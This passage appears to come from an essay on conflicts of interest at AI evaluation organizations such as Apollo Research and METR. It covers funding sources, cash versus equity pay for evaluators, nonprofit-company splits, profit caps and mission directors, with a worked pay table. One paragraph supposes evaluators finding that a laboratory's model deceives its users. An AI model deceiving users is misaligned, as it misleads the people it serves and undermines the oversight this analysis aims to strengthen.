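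Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts in older industries are, at least until the field finds a better system. An evaluator who is paid the market price doesn't owe the laboratory a favor. But the laboratory still chooses and pays its own evaluator, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

METR charges the laboratories no fee, but it still depends on them for free access to their models. It could pay for access to released models instead, but it could not buy access to an unreleased one if the laboratory refused.

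METR's ban on donations could be costly because it excludes Anthropic's newly rich staff, who may be the largest group of new donors to AI safety. METR has raised plenty of money without them. Its *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly four times its Audacious Project grant. That would pay each of its 25 technical staff an extra $600,000 a year for more than four and a half years, though METR plans to spend it on research, risk assessments and incident investigations. A less famous nonprofit might be unable to replace the donors it turned away.

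Apollo Research seems to have lost little so far by refusing investment from laboratories. None of the investors it named in its first round was a frontier laboratory, and it still had more offers than it needed. But later rounds are larger, and technology companies supply much of the money for AI start-ups. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) reports that deals involving corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital generative AI start-ups raised in 2023. Much of that presumably went to a few large developers, so the figure overstates what a testing company would lose by turning such investors away.

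Money can also come from a laboratory indirectly. A laboratory might invest through a fund it helps to run, as Anthropic did with Goodfire, or pay for three years of tests in advance. Apollo's published rule concerns organizations, so it may not cover an Anthropic employee who invests her own money, though METR's donation rule does cover employees. An evaluator's funders should ask every year what fraction of its income comes from each laboratory, including through funds and employees.

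### What METR has been willing to publish

A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post criticizing evaluators such as Apollo and METR, defended the movement of people between evaluators and laboratories, arguing that expertise is rare. The commenter thought critics should point to evaluators' bad decisions, not their associations. Looking at decisions is also a good way to judge safeguards, and METR has made at least one relevant decision.

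In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

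Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. So a laboratory doesn't always punish an evaluator for calling its evidence weak. However, METR agreed with Anthropic that the model was safe enough, which was the question that mattered most commercially. The relationship would have faced a much harder test if METR had found Opus 5.5 too dangerous to release.

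### Paying evaluators only in cash

Apollo's published conflict rules leave open whether staff who evaluate models can own shares in Apollo. Apollo wrote them in November 2025, two months before it announced that it would become a company with investors, and its blog shows no newer version through October 2026. The published rules are only "some details" of an internal policy, which may contain more. Anyone considering a job there should ask whether evaluators receive stock options and who can overrule their findings.

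The simplest safeguard would be Adam Scholl's suggestion to pay evaluators in cash and give options only to product staff. This is particularly relevant to Apollo Research because its evaluation and product work may have the same customers. It wants to sell its monitoring tools first to companies that lead in developing or using AI agents. Suppose Apollo is about to sell a laboratory $2 million of monitoring software when its evaluators find that the laboratory's new model deceives its users. Evaluators paid only in cash would have much less reason to worry about the sale than evaluators with options, though their chief executive might still raise it with them.

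An audit partner at an accounting firm may not be paid for selling other services to a company she audits, and the SEC also forbids accounting firms to provide certain services, such as bookkeeping, to companies they audit. An evaluator could similarly ban bonuses for referring laboratories to its sales team. It could go further and refuse to sell monitoring software to any laboratory it evaluates, but Apollo might then lose some of its best customers.

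Paying evaluators in cash deters candidates who are optimistic about the company, and managers who want to hire them may try to get around the rule by promising options after a move to a product job, or by paying a bonus that depends on the company's valuation. MIT's phrase "contingent ownership interests" would cover the promised options but probably not the bonus, so a good policy should mention both. The rule is failing if evaluators regularly move to the product team shortly before the company raises money.

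### Putting evaluations in a separate organization

With separate pay, one chief executive and one board still run both kinds of work. A stronger safeguard would put the evaluators in a nonprofit and the product team in a company, with different boards, staff and bank accounts. The nonprofit could then publish a report that drove away one of the company's customers, and nobody who wrote it would lose money.

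If the nonprofit owns the company, as some foundations own businesses, it may depend on the company's profits for its budget. It would then have the same reason to please laboratories, though its staff would have no personal stakes. If other people own the company, the nonprofit is more independent but has to find its own donors.

Founders who split an organization into a nonprofit and a company may be tempted to transfer the nonprofit's software and research to the company at a low price. Apollo Research avoided this by using an outside valuation, but it moved its evaluations into the company along with its products. In January 2026 it had not decided the nonprofit's future, although one possibility was to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on building up the field of evaluations.

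Splitting into a nonprofit and a company is expensive for a small organization. If a second director, finance manager and lawyer together cost $1 million a year, a nonprofit with ten evaluators would spend $100,000 a year per evaluator on them. Researchers would also find it harder to share tools with the product team, and a laboratory might have to approve every transfer of confidential information. The split has failed in practice if the same person runs both organizations, or if the nonprofit delays a report on a laboratory while the company negotiates a contract with that laboratory.

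### Capping what shares can pay

A cap leaves staff with equity but limits how much they can make from it, as OpenAI's profit participation units did. If the invented safety company capped each employee's gain at $2 million, the expected value of the researcher's options in the original offer would fall from $531,000 to about $288,000.

A cap would barely change what the options are worth to a cautious researcher. With $500,000 in other wealth and a risk aversion of 2, she valued the original options at $109,000 and would value the capped ones at $105,000, because gains above $2 million were so unlikely that they mattered little to her. A cap mainly discourages optimists. With the better odds used earlier, it would cut the options' expected value from $1.9 million to about $730,000.

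A $2 million cap also does little to protect her judgment. If the evaluator is worth $200 million, her 0.25% is worth $500,000 before the strike cost, far below the cap. She still loses $200,000 if a laboratory that provides 40% of the revenue leaves.

A founder's stake is large enough for a cap to matter. Suppose she owns 20% and can receive at most $10 million, a limit she reaches when the company is worth $50 million. If the company's value falls from $200 million to $120 million after a harsh report, she loses nothing, whereas without the cap she would lose $16 million. Selling to a laboratory for $300 million would not increase her payout either.

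Weiss doubts that caps work well at AI developers, partly because owners may profit in other ways. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a start-up's technology or to sell it computing power, and a cap doesn't limit those benefits. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. An employee has fewer such opportunities, so a cap should affect her more than it affects Microsoft. But a founder could raise her own salary, or have the evaluator buy services from another company she owns. Either would be a sign that the cap is failing, as would a board that raises the cap whenever she gets close to it.

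His other objection is that capped owners may become too cautious about money. They gain little from future growth, so they have less reason to accept a loss now for a better reputation later. Suppose the invented evaluator is worth only $60 million. A harsh report that drives away the same 40% of revenue would lower its value to $36 million and the founder's payout from $10 million to $7.2 million. If the report also earned the company a reputation for honesty that eventually raised its value to $500 million, her payout would still be capped at $10 million. She might therefore soften a report that an uncapped founder would publish.

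### Independent directors and Apollo's mission seats

Apollo Research has tried to protect its mission by reserving board seats for "mission directors". It reserved one of the board's three seats when it became a company in January 2026, and it will reserve the sixth if the board grows to that size. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and a special mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations.

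Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first of these seats. He is a reassuring choice, since he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he thought it could cost him most of his family's wealth. But the safeguard also has to work after he leaves, and Apollo didn't explain in its announcement who will choose his successor, or whether the other directors or shareholders can remove a mission director who opposes them.

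The mission directors are also in a minority. On the current board, the other two members can outvote a mission director. If the board grew to five before Apollo filled the sixth seat, Kokotajlo would have one vote in five. On a full board of six, the other members could outvote the two mission directors by four to two. The special mandate helps mission directors justify their votes but doesn't give them more votes. They would have more power if certain decisions, such as selling Apollo to a laboratory or changing its conflict policy, needed a mission director's consent. Apollo said it was still working on other governance mechanisms, which might include such a veto.

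Weiss argues that even a majority of independent directors may have less power than it appears to. An AI developer depends on funders, suppliers of computing power and key employees, all of whom can put pressure on the board. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. A laboratory can put equivalent pressure on an evaluator by threatening to withdraw its models. The evaluator's directors might agree to remove a finding from one report so that it can keep testing.

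He also distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. An independent director has less reason to put profit first, but she usually knows less about the technology than the founders do. She may miss a danger they would have seen, or wrongly block a safe product because she doesn't trust their advice. At an evaluator, a mission director might have to judge whether a proposed redaction hides an important result. She would need to understand the test and talk to the researchers who ran it, without a manager controlling what they tell her.

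Weiss thinks unusual governance and limits on profit may deter investors and talented staff. His argument is about developers, which need far more money than evaluators do. The mission seats don't seem to have deterred Apollo's first investors, although Apollo had chosen investors who supported its mission. Such safeguards could deter or attract employees, since some former OpenAI staff claim that nonprofit oversight attracted recruits. A mission seat doesn't reduce employees' pay, so it should deter fewer of them than a profit cap.

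Outsiders can look for several warning signs. The company might pay its mission directors in options, giving them the same conflict of interest as everyone else. It might leave a director's seat empty for months, or show directors a report only after the laboratory has approved it. A director who never disagrees with management may simply be working with good managers, but she should be able to name a decision she changed.

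### A worked allocation of cash and equity

The hypothetical evaluator with $10 million in revenue and a $200 million valuation could combine several of these safeguards. Suppose it has a founder who is chief executive, a head of evaluations, 10 evaluators, 12 product staff and two independent directors. The last column shows how much value each person's equity would lose if the evaluator lost the laboratory that provides 40% of its revenue.

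| Role | Yearly cash per person | Equity per person | Loss on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | $400,000 | None | Nothing |
| Head of evaluations | $500,000 | None | Nothing |
| Product staff | $300,000 | Options on 0.25% after dilution | $200,000 |
| Founder | $300,000 | 20%, with a limit of $10 million on her payout | Nothing |
| Independent director | $50,000 | None | Nothing |

The evaluators' $400,000 is near the middle of METR's range. It should satisfy the cautious candidate, who valued the company's options at only about $27,000 a year and now receives an extra $100,000 in cash. An evaluator who believes the company will be worth $5 billion would prefer the options and might go elsewhere.

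The head of evaluations should decide what the company publishes, and the independent directors should settle disputes. The founder can correct errors and point out confidential information, but she can't soften a conclusion. The cap removes her loss only while the company is worth more than $50 million, so she shouldn't make the final decision even at its current value. Product staff still stand to lose $200,000 each, so they shouldn't see draft reports on their customers.

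Someone will eventually want to move from the product team to evaluations. Any important report could affect the value of her options, so recusing her from reports on one laboratory wouldn't be enough. The company could buy the options back when she moves. If she had been granted them on the terms of the earlier offer and all of them had vested, this would cost up to $437,500.

The plan costs $8.5 million a year in cash, before benefits, computing or rent. This is $1.2 million more than if the evaluators and their head earned $300,000 each like the product staff. If the big laboratory left, revenue would fall to $6 million and the company could no longer afford everyone. The evaluators would therefore have reason to fear for their jobs even though they would own no shares. The company could reduce that fear by setting aside $4.5 million, a year's pay for the evaluation team. Donors might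 fund this reserve, since it would protect the research and not the shareholders.

If the company had no extra money for salaries, it could save the same $1.2 million by employing seven evaluators instead of ten. Ten evaluators with options may be the better choice for a company that mainly sells monitoring tools and occasionally tests a model. If governments rely on the company's reports to decide whether a model is safe to release, seven evaluators without options would probably be better.
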